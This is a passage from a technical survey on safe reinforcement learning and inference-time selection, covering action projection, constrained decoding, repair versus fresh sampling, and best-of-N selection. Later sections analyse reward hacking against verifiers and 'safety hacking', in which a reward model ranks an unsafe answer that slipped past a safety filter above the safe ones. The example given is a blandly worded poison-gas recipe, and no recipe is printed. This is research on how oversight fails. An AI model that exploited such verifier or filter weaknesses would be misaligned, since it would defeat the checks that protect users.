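Suppose an untrained policy picks speeds uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and only speeds between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe. Replacing unsafe speeds with random safe ones spreads the results evenly over the safe range. A simple form of masking does the same by halving every speed. Projection leaves half the speeds unchanged and moves a quarter to −0.5 and a quarter to 0.5, so the policy trains far more often at those two limits than at any other speed.

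In the quadrotor experiment, random replacement earned more reward than projection and required fewer interventions. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a similar controller to build on, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection calculation without a solution. Several projections in a row, each to the edge of the safe set, also quickly left the policy with very few safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues base their advice on two small balancing tasks and call for harder tests.

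Projection also hides information from the learner. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. In the earlier example, where a cart approaching a wall has a speed limit of 0.4, the filter turns proposals of 0.5 and 1.0 into the same command. The cart moves identically and earns the same reward, so the learner has no evidence that 0.5 was nearly right and 1.0 was far off. With several motors, the filter maps every unsafe action that lies straight out from a given point on the edge of the safe set to that point.

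How much this matters depends on where the engineer puts the filter. If it counts as part of the robot's surroundings, the learner estimates the value of each proposed action, and those estimates should come out flat across all the aliased actions. If the filter is part of the policy, the learner calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the result. For the cart,

$$u^*=\min(u,\,0.4),\qquad \frac{du^*}{du}=0\quad\text{for } u>0.4,$$

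so the calculation gives no direction in which to improve. Markgraf and colleagues found this second arrangement more fragile. With a learning algorithm called TD3, several training runs failed to converge on the harder of four test tasks, while the first arrangement had no such trouble. Learned estimates are never perfectly flat, and their errors may leave enough of a slope for learning to continue.

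The usual remedy is a penalty for needing correction, such as

$$w\,(u-u^*)^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. With $w=1$, a proposal of 1.0 costs 0.36 and a proposal of 0.5 costs only 0.01, so the learner can tell them apart again. Penalties of this kind improved TD3 on all four tasks when the filter was part of the policy, although that arrangement took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as the other. With a second algorithm, A2C, penalties slightly reduced performance on a navigation task whose best route ran close to obstacles.

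A policy trained without such a penalty may never learn to propose safe actions itself. It can still do its job because the filter makes its proposals safe, but its performance then depends on that filter. If an engineer later tightens the speed limit, the robot may no longer complete its task.

### Valid at every step, distorted as a whole

When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, masking sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest. For a single choice, rejection sampling produces the same distribution. But a text is a long series of choices, and masking at each choice produces a different distribution from rejecting whole texts.

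Programmers use masking to guarantee that a language model's output has the right syntax. At each step, the software blocks every token after which no valid output is possible. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use five-bit strings to show what goes wrong. A string is valid if it is 00000 or begins with 1, so 17 of the 32 strings are valid. The model picks every bit at random, so all 32 strings are equally likely before masking.

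Rejection sampling discards the 15 invalid strings and returns each valid one with probability 1/17. Masking allows both 0 and 1 as the first bit, because either can lead to a valid string, so half of all outputs begin with 0. After a first bit of 0, it allows only zeros, so it returns 00000 with probability 1/2, more than eight times the probability under rejection sampling. It returns each of the other 16 valid strings with probability 1/32.

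The mistake lies in ignoring how likely each choice is to end well. The correct probability of the next token $x_i$, given the text so far, satisfies

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\text{valid})\ \propto\ p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;c(x_{\le i}),$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, without masking, would go on to complete a valid string. After a first bit of 0, the model must produce four more zeros, so $c=1/16$. After a 1, $c=1$. The two options then have weights 1/32 and 1/2, which gives the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. For real text, $c$ involves a sum over every possible continuation, which is far too large to calculate.

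This distortion can make outputs worse. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, had Llama-3.1-8B turn 1,034 questions into database queries. With masking, 52.5 per cent of the queries returned the right answer, against 57.6 per cent with rejection sampling. Both methods enforced the same grammar, so the difference lies in whether the query answered the question. This is good evidence that selection keeps outputs more coherent, although a gain of five points is modest.

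### Rejection sampling with a memory

Rejection sampling can be impractically slow when valid outputs are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the same Llama model wrote test files for SQLite, a database program, and only 2 of 500 followed the required grammar.

CARS, the method of Parys and colleagues, reduces the waste by recording which prefixes cannot lead to a valid output. Suppose the first draw in the five-bit example is 01101. Plain rejection sampling discards the string and draws again with the same 17/32 chance of success. CARS records that no valid string begins with 01, which rules out eight strings and raises the chance of success on the next draw to 17/24. If that draw is 00110, CARS also rules out the four strings that begin with 001, and the chance rises to 17/20.

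CARS can also rule out invalid strings during a successful draw. While producing 00000, it checks the alternatives at each step and rules out every string that begins with 01, 001, 0001 or 00001. Only the 17 valid strings remain, so every later draw succeeds. The distribution stays correct throughout because CARS removes only invalid strings and rescales the probabilities of the others by a common factor.

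On the database questions, CARS needed 1.11 draws per query, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection sampling, and answered 57.8 per cent correctly. In a chemistry test, it needed 183 draws to find 100 suitable molecules, compared with 793. CARS works less well when a rule can be checked only late in the text. For example, if a particular word must appear at position 20, each failure rules out just one of a vast number of openings.

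Özgü and colleagues accept a small error in exchange for speed. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model to estimate $c$ from the state of the software that checks the grammar. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, its outputs were four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking's, and SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long.

### What this implies for rewriting

Masking happens while the model is writing, so these results apply to rewriting only by analogy. Both methods can fail when a check approves each small change without evaluating the whole output. For example, coding models removed a network setting that an analyzer had flagged, which made the application unreachable. But a masked generator cannot change its first 0 once it is written, while a rewriter can see the entire draft and change any part of it.

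Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a procedure that is closer to rewriting and adds a selection step after each edit:

1. Generate a valid text with masking.
2. Keep its opening up to a random point and regenerate the rest, again with masking.
3. Replace the old version $w$ with the new version $w'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right\},$$
and otherwise keep the old one. Here $P$ is the model's own probability for a text, and $q(w'\mid w)$ is the probability that step 2 turns $w$ into $w'$.
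4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The formula compensates for texts that masking produces too often. In the simplest version, step 2 regenerates the whole string. A change from 00000 to any other valid string then always goes through, but a change back goes through only one time in 16. In each round, 00000 gives way to another string with probability 1/2, and any other string gives way to 00000 with probability 1/32. If $m$ is the long-run probability of 00000, these flows balance when

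$$\frac{m}{2}=\frac{1-m}{32},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{1}{17}.$$

After five rounds, the probability has already fallen from 0.5 to about 0.07, close to the correct 0.059.

Repeated edits can therefore, in principle, produce texts with the same probabilities as the generator's own valid outputs. Ordinary rewriting doesn't guarantee this, because the acceptance step requires the generator's probabilities and the chance of making each edit in reverse. A system that tells a model to fix a paragraph normally calculates neither.

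### Selection can break up a plan

A selected chunk of robot movement is coherent in itself, but a task takes many chunks, and selecting each one separately can make the robot switch between plans. Drawing more candidates creates more opportunities to interrupt a plan that was working. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side and has started to the left. The policy now proposes a leftward chunk 90 per cent of the time and a rightward one 10 per cent of the time. With one draw, the robot turns back in 10 per cent of cases. With eight candidates, the chance that at least one goes right is $1-0.9^8$, or 57 per cent, and the robot turns back if the verifier scores a rightward chunk highest.

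The robot systems CoVer-VLA and VERITAS raised success rates while selecting chunk by chunk, so on their tasks the better choices outweighed any harm from switching. Success rates do not measure how much a robot switches, because one that wavers between two routes and still finishes counts as a success. Römer and colleagues measured a related effect by having PACS treat each movement in a chunk separately. Average success fell from 69–72 to 41–44 per cent. The policy's plan stayed the same, so the likely cause was stop-and-start motion rather than switching between plans, but the result shows how much breaking up chunks can reduce success.

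A verifier can discourage switching between plans by scoring every chunk against a single plan. VERITAS scores chunks against the path it draws at the start, so its scores don't account for a hand that appears later. Executing more of each chunk before selecting again also gives the robot fewer chances to switch, but makes it slower to react.

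## Selection and repair compared at equal computing cost

A system that repairs its output usually beats one that makes a single attempt, but part of the gain comes from trying again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a small code model that solved 56.6 per cent of a set of short Python tasks on its first attempt. When Verma showed it each failed program with the test output and allowed up to eight retries, it solved 68.8 per cent. When Verma allowed the same number of retries but gave it only the original task each time, it solved 74.9 per cent.

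A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same budget, so that repair gets credit only for what it achieves beyond extra fresh drafts.

### What counts as an equal budget

Researchers measure the budget in programs, tokens or time, and the choice can decide the result of the comparison. Suppose the model reads a 200-token task description and writes a 300-token program for each fresh draft. For a repair, it also reads the failed program and a 100-token error report, and it may write a 150-token explanation before the new program. A repair with an explanation then uses as much of the budget as one fresh draft if the budget is measured in programs, 1.5 fresh drafts if it is measured in tokens written, and 2.1 if it is measured in all tokens read and written.

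Let $p$ be the chance that a fresh draft works, $r$ the chance that a repair works, and $c$ the cost of a repair measured in fresh drafts. If attempts are independent, the repair fails with probability $1-r$, and fresh drafts for the same money all fail with probability $(1-p)^c$. Repair is the better purchase when

$$r>1-(1-p)^c .$$

With $p=0.3$, a repair has to work more than 30 per cent of the time to beat selection at $c=1$, 41 per cent at $c=1.5$ and 53 per cent at $c=2.1$. A repair that works 45 per cent of the time therefore beats selection under the first two ways of counting compute but not the third.

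The comparison changes again when measured by elapsed time, because fresh drafts can run in parallel while each repair has to wait for the one before it. If each draft or repair takes 20 seconds to write and test, eight drafts take 20 seconds on eight machines, but one draft followed by seven repairs takes 160. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compares coding agents at equal waiting time. Longer sessions helped most at first, and once that gain levelled off, most further improvement came from running sessions in parallel.

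### Repair trees

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, set the terms for this comparison. They organised repair as a tree:

1. Sample $n_p$ programs from the model and run the tests on each. Stop if one passes them all.
2. For each failed program, give the model the program and its error message. The model writes an explanation of the fault and a repaired program, and does this $n_r$ times.
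3. Run the tests on the repairs.

The tree contains up to $n_p+n_p n_r$ programs, and the baseline samples the same number of new programs from the same model. A method succeeds if at least one of its programs passes every test.

On APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 reached 1.05 times the baseline's pass rate when it wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it reached 0.97 times the baseline's pass rate. The budgets were nearly the same, at 20 and 22 programs.

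A simple model shows why the number of first drafts matters. Suppose every first draft fails, half are close enough to a solution to be fixable, and each repair of a fixable draft works 60 per cent of the time. With ten drafts and one repair each, at least one repair works 97 per cent of the time. With two drafts, both are beyond fixing in a quarter of cases, so even with ten repairs each, at least one repair works only 75 per cent of the time.

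Olausson and colleagues also measured the budget in tokens, which counts the explanations generated during repair, and found the same overall trends. They could not easily predict when repair would do better. A model that is good at fixing programs for one kind of problem tends to be good at solving that kind of problem from scratch, so $r$ and $p$ rise together.

The quality of the explanation greatly affected how often repairs succeeded. Sixteen programmers explained the errors in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs using their explanations. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3 per cent with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6 per cent with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The experiment shows what better feedback could achieve, but it isn't an equal-budget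 comparison because nobody recorded how long the programmers took.

The study used Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far better at both writing and debugging code, so the study's design is now more useful than its numerical results.

### Why revision explores less

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering and often correct themselves along the way, so they might also revise well. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. In parallel sampling, the model solves the problem several times independently. In sequential sampling, it sees either its latest solution or all its earlier ones and answers again, for up to eight rounds.

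Parallel sampling did better with the same number of solutions. It returned the most common answer on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions, and the program that passed the most tests on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 167 programming problems. Gu and colleagues then examined three possible reasons for the gap.

Parallel sampling produces several solutions and selects one, while a sequential chain normally returns its last solution. Gu and colleagues therefore tried selecting from the solutions in each sequential chain too. In mathematics, majority voting did not improve the sequential results. In programming, selecting the best program in each chain narrowed parallel sampling's lead but did not eliminate it. Selection helped because some chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one. The lead widened with a more accurate selector that also used the benchmark's hidden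 tests.

Distraction from longer input does not appear to explain why models do worse when they see their earlier solutions. A model that saw only its latest solution had about as much input as one starting afresh, and it still did worse. Gu and colleagues also put unrelated program files before the question. With 32,000 tokens of this code, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2 per cent of the programming problems per attempt, compared with 62.2 per cent with none. Its best-of-eight score was 77.84 per cent in both cases.

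The remaining explanation is that earlier answers keep the model from trying anything different, and several results support it. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much less reasoning when it could see earlier solutions, averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens in the later rounds. Its programs were also more alike in sequential sampling, with an average similarity of 0.96 compared with 0.88 in parallel sampling, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program in rounds five, seven and eight, although it kept receiving error messages showing that the program was wrong.

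To separate exploration from the quality of a single answer, Gu and colleagues put a chain of earlier solutions in the prompt and then sampled several new ones. The earlier solutions improved the result when the model drew one new sample. When it drew several, ordinary parallel sampling was better, and drawing more samples after a long chain added little.

This study measures the budget in solutions rather than tokens, which may be unfair to revision. If a revising model writes less reasoning per answer, it could do more rounds with the same number of tokens. More rounds might not help much, though, since Gemini's programming score stayed flat as the chain of visible solutions grew.

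Better feedback helped. When the model also received errors from the hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up on the two larger models but not on the smallest. An operator would not normally have those tests. Like the result with human explanations for GPT-4, this suggests that revision loses much of its value when the feedback is poor.

### Newer comparisons, from small models to coding agents

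Verma's experiment separates the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of seeing the test output. After a failure, the model received the original task alone, the task with its failed program and only a notice that the program was wrong, or the task with its failed program and the test output. In a fourth condition, it also had to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting the program. The table shows the share of 378 tasks solved within eight retries.

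| Model size | Task alone | Failed program | With test output | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the two smaller models, including the failed program in the prompt made results worse, and including the test output made no measurable difference. At 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts and the best form of repair were statistically tied. Fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every size. When the prompt included the failed program, models returned a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh. Adding solved examples from other tasks changed nothing, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' view that the problem comes from the model's earlier answer rather than the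 length of the prompt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small code models, found that repair using facts from running the program tied with fresh attempts at an equal output budget.

Verma found that the harm shrank as first attempts improved, since a good first attempt is a better starting point for a repair. Larger models in Arimbur (2026), *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, fit this pattern. With up to five attempts on each of 164 short programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8 per cent by repair and 79.9 per cent with fresh samples. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 per cent by repair and 90.9 per cent with fresh samples, a difference of only four problems.

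Arimbur also reports that, for the 70B model, repair used 112,000 tokens and fresh sampling used 231,000. That comparison favours repair, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-sampling figure covers all five samples for every problem. If fresh samples pass about as often as the model's first drafts did, an operator who stopped at the first success would have needed at most about 276 samples instead of 820. At the average sample length, that is roughly 78,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

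The best recent evidence for repair comes from problems with a graded score, where a program can always be a little better. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 optimisation problems from programming contests. They gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, counting everything the model read or wrote.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
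|---|---|---|
| Fresh programs only | 96 | 1,426 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Chains of six programs, each from a fresh start | 54 | 1,560 |

The short chains beat fresh programs by 133 points, although they tested only slightly more than half as many programs. One long chain gained much less, which is consistent with a lack of exploration, but with more public test cases the differences among the revision methods were no longer statistically clear. The advantage over fresh programs also varied with the problems: on ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, fresh programs scored 75.2 and the short chains 73.2.

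Coding agents spend far more than 600,000 tokens on some tasks. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, followed four agents on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. They rated the solutions on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. This scale gives fresh attempts a simple benchmark. If one system keeps the best of $n$ independent attempts and another the best of $m$, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the $n+m$. The odds are therefore $n$ to $m$, and the lead is

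$$400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}.$$

Making ten times as many fresh attempts adds 400 points on any problem. Several of the four agents gained faster than this at small budgets, so revising their work was worth more than starting again, but all four gained more slowly than this at the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, three separate sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82 and 89 per cent of comparisons respectively.

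In these results, fresh attempts work better for weak models and uninformative feedback, while revision works better for capable models on problems where progress can be measured after each round. The advantage of revision eventually disappears in long chains, which is one reason to split the computing budget between new drafts and repairs.

### Does the result carry over to safety?

Olausson and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and the newer comparisons all measured correctness, so none of them shows which method produces safer outputs with the same amount of computation. The better method could be different for safety, because both $p$ and $r$ change when outputs are judged on safety instead of correctness.

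A precise error report raises $r$, the chance that a repair succeeds. Suppose a code model writes a safe database query in only 1 per cent of fresh drafts, but fixes an unsafe one 25 per cent of the time when it receives a record of a successful attack. One repair is then as likely to produce a safe query as about 29 fresh drafts, and it would not plausibly use anywhere near 29 times as many tokens as one draft. Repair can also use few tokens. Lunghi and colleagues rolled back generation at an analyzer's alert, which kept the total output between 0.9 and 1.9 times that of a single draft.

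The same low $p$ can favour fresh drafts if safety requires a different design. For example, a model given its old calculator built on `eval` may return a similar program, while a fresh draft might start from a safe design. A low $p$ alone therefore does not settle the choice, which depends on whether a small change to the usual draft would make it safe.

Fresh drafts may vary less in security than in correctness. *HardSecBench* (2026) tested models that write hardware designs and found that allowing five attempts mainly raised the share that worked and barely changed security scores for most models. Independent attempts often repeated the same weakness. *DualGauge* (2025) drew five programs per task from each of three models. For 76, 85 and 91 per cent of tasks, none of the five was both correct and secure, so selection could not have succeeded. Not all of those failures concern security,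 since two of the models produced a working program for only about 44 per cent of tasks.

These figures weaken the case for selection without showing that repair would do better on the same tasks. The studies of repair, in turn, don't show whether selection would do better. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most two revisions within fixed token limits and judged the results with hidden tests of function and security. Repair started from the same drafts as the unrepaired condition, so any change was due to the repair. Structured feedback, which put failed security tests first, fixed 80 failing programs and broke none. Complete error logs fixed 83 and broke three. But the study did not test generating fresh drafts instead of revising.

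Liang and colleagues also show that repair may rarely be triggered. On 11 tasks chosen without regard to the models' results, only 21 of 110 first drafts failed a visible test and triggered feedback, and repair fixed four of them. The other drafts were accepted unchanged, including some that failed the hidden tests. A system that stopped at the first passing draft would have accepted the same programs, so extra computing helps neither method when the visible tests miss the flaw.

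*Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) matches budgets, but it compares repeated repair with a single round of repair, not with selection. Le and colleagues' comparison of feedback sources also used revision in every arm, though their attack-based verifier could have selected among five fresh drafts instead. An experiment comparing that kind of selection with repair, using the same number of tokens for each method and hidden tests to score the results, would nearly settle the question for code.

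The comparison is less settled for chat than for code. No test fails when a chat reply is harmful, so the feedback is another model's opinion, and that kind of feedback did little to improve code. Both methods can still use compute efficiently, since a chat model often produces a safe reply on a second attempt and many unsafe replies can be repaired with a small deletion.

### Deadlines on a moving robot

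For a robot near people, response time is often a better basis for comparison than equal computation, because a late answer is useless however little computation it took. The filter of Römer and colleagues runs at 1 kHz, which gives it one millisecond for each check, while the selection system CoVer-VLA needs 453 milliseconds to generate and score 16 candidate movements. A hand approaching at 1 metre per second travels 1 millimetre between two checks of the filter, but 45 centimetres during one selection.

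Testing each candidate in a simulator adds delay. If one simulation takes 50 milliseconds, running 16 in sequence takes 800 milliseconds. Running them in parallel takes 50 milliseconds, which is still 50 cycles of the filter, and generating the candidates takes additional time.

A selection system can avoid some of this delay by choosing the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. The arm then moves without pausing, but its next movement is based on a camera image that is almost half a second old. An image that old is acceptable when the arm is reaching for a carrot on a table, but dangerous when a person's hand is nearby and may have moved. A faster verifier would barely speed up CoVer-VLA, since generating the candidates takes nearly all of its time.

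## How selection picks out the verifier's mistakes

Drawing more candidates takes time and can make the selected output worse. A real verifier scores some candidates too highly, which makes them more likely to be selected. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that the selected one was chosen because of such an error. With a perfect verifier, the output selected from 100 candidates would be, on average, at least as good as the one selected from ten.

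### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose five chat replies each deserve a score of 6. The verifier's errors are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the scores run from 4 to 8. The errors average zero, but best-of-N returns the reply with the error of +2. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-N.

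When candidates differ in quality, the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Let the score $S$ be the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

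If quality and the verifier's error both have a variance of 1, then on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. With 1,000 candidates, those averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The larger pool nearly doubles both the overestimate and the winner's quality.

Independent normal errors therefore reduce the gain from searching but never make a larger $N$ harmful. Quality can fall as $N$ grows if the verifier is less reliable on its highest-scoring outputs than on ordinary ones, for instance because those outputs are unlike its training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps preferring longer answers after the extra length stops helping.

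A small calculation shows the effect. Rank everything the generator might produce by its score, and let $u$ be an output's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose an output's true quality equals $u$, except that the top 1 per cent of outputs are worthless. The winner of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so its average quality is

$$\int_0^{0.99} u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.99)^{N+1}.$$

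The expected quality of the selected output is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.81 for ten, 0.36 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 500. The verifier ranks 99 per cent of outputs perfectly, but with 500 draws the selected output almost always comes from the worthless 1 per cent.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models in 2022. Because paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, used those to select among a GPT-3 model's answers, and scored the selected answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

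True quality rose with $N$ and then fell. The curve fitted

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in true quality over a single draw, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The quantity under the root is the usual formula for how far best-of-N moves from the generator. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $N=1{,}000$ and then tested it in a new experiment with up to 60,000 candidates. Larger reward models, and models trained on more comparisons, held up better.

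According to the formula, quality declines slowly after its peak. It peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 100 candidates, the gain does not disappear until about five million. In the invented case with a worthless top 1 per cent, quality collapses much sooner because the verifier fails completely in that range.

More training data raises the peak, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 41 per cent between a thousand comparisons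 and a million. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact form is uncertain. In their theoretical model, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt.

Newer reward models still have such weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source ones of different sizes and families and found all of them vulnerable.

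Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large the loss can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs. Best-of-N makes any output at most $N$ times as likely as in a single draw, so the mean squared error on the winners is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error on the winner could reach 0.2 with 16 candidates and 0.5 with 100. They prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate. These are worst cases, but an operator who knows only the average error cannot rule them out.

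### Safety hacking

Filter-then-rank selection can also have this problem, even though the filter is meant to remove dangerous candidates before the ranking begins. Wachi and colleagues show that the system can return an unsafe output that passed the filter, which they call safety hacking. This happens in two stages. First, the filter passes a few unsafe outputs, which they call contamination. The ranking may then prefer those outputs to the safe ones, which they call amplification.

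Suppose someone asks a chat model how to make a poisonous gas. The filter catches nearly every recipe but passes one that is blandly worded. The other accepted candidates are refusals. A reward model that scores helpfulness may rank the recipe first because it answers the question. With one draw, the user will probably get a refusal, but with hundreds of draws, a single accepted recipe may be selected over all the refusals.

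To make this exact, let $A$ be the set of accepted outputs that are truly safe and $B$ the set of accepted outputs that are unsafe. For a reward score $t$, define the upper tails

$$\Psi_A(t)=\Pr[y\in A,\ \hat r(y)>t],\qquad \Psi_B(t)=\Pr[y\in B,\ \hat r(y)>t],$$

where $y$ is a single draw from the generator and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. For every $t$, the probability that filter-then-rank selection returns an unsafe output is at least

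$$\big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N-\big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N .$$

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted candidate scores above $t$. The second is the probability that no accepted candidate, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$. Their difference is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted candidate scores above $t$ and no safe one does, in which case the selected candidate must be unsafe.

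The theorem on upper tails describes what happens as $N$ grows. Among $N$ candidates, the expected number of safe accepted ones above $t$ is $N\Psi_A(t)$, and the expected number of unsafe ones is $N\Psi_B(t)$. If there are thresholds $t_N$ for which

$$N\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0\quad\text{and}\quad N\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty ,$$

then the probability of returning an unsafe output tends to 1. In words, if there is a range of high scores where unsafe candidates become plentiful while safe ones remain absent, drawing enough candidates makes an unsafe choice practically certain. The filter may let through very few unsafe outputs, and this still holds.

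The simplest case is one in which some unsafe outputs pass the filter and outscore every safe one. Let $t$ be the highest score that any safe accepted output can get, so that $\Psi_A(t)=0$, and suppose $\Psi_B(t)=0.01$. The lower bound becomes

$$1-(0.99)^N ,$$

which is 1 per cent for one candidate, 15 per cent for 16, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates would not produce this growth.

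Such a case can occur even when the filter scores well on average. Wachi and colleagues construct one in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs are unsafe but accepted, while the root-mean-square errors of both the safety model and the reward model shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. About $3/\varepsilon$ candidates are enough for a 95 per cent chance of an unsafe choice. That is 300 candidates when $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100, which is a realistic number, but 30,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, which is more than most systems would ever draw. A better filter therefore lowers the risk for any fixed number of candidates $N$, even though the chance of an unsafe choice still approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

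More candidates can make selection safer or less safe, depending on whether the top scores are more inflated for safe or unsafe outputs. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and accepted, 1 per cent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. When the reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe accepted candidates as on the safe ones, unsafe choices rose from 2.3 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When the errors were equally small on both kinds, unsafe choices fell to zero by 32 candidates, because the safe outputs were truly better and the reward model ranked them higher.

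### Contamination and amplification in a language model

Wachi and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in real models. They took 714 harmful prompts from three public collections and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. They counted an answer as unsafe if a classifier from the HarmBench project labeled it unsafe.

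An unsafe answer is selected either because no safe candidate passed the filter or because it outscored every safe candidate that did. The first becomes rarer as the system draws more candidates, so any increase in unsafe selections must come from the second. The table shows each as a percentage of the cases in which at least one answer passed.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe choices, N = 1 | Unsafe choices, N = 256 | No safe candidate, N = 256 | Unsafe outscored safe, N = 256 |
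|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

When the Beaver reward model ranked the candidates, drawing more of them made the system less safe. As the number of candidates $N$ grew, the chosen answers got higher Beaver scores but lower ratings from GPT-5-mini, a separate judge that penalised both unsafe and useless answers. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend. The candidate answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were the same, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. Among answers that passed the filter, unsafe ones were more likely than safe ones to get very high Beaver scores, whereas safe ones were more likely to reach the top of Skywork's scale.

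This is convincing evidence for the mechanism, but the increase is modest. With 256 candidates, unsafe choices rose by about four percentage points with one filter and under three with the other, far below the certainty that the theorem allows in the limit. Skywork's good result does not guarantee safety at larger $N$, since a rare high-scoring unsafe answer may not have appeared among 256 draws. HarmBench's classifier is also a learned model, so some of the apparent safety failures may be classification errors.

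An operator's safety evaluation should include the reward model even when a separate filter handles safety, because testing the filter alone would have given the same result for the first two rows of the table.

### Robots that trust a faulty simulator

A robot's verifier can make a different kind of mistake by predicting the wrong movement. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* using LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to handle objects without grasping them dangerously or touching obstacles or human hands. They ran each of 60 task cases ten times per setting and let the policy propose up to 75 action chunks at each decision.

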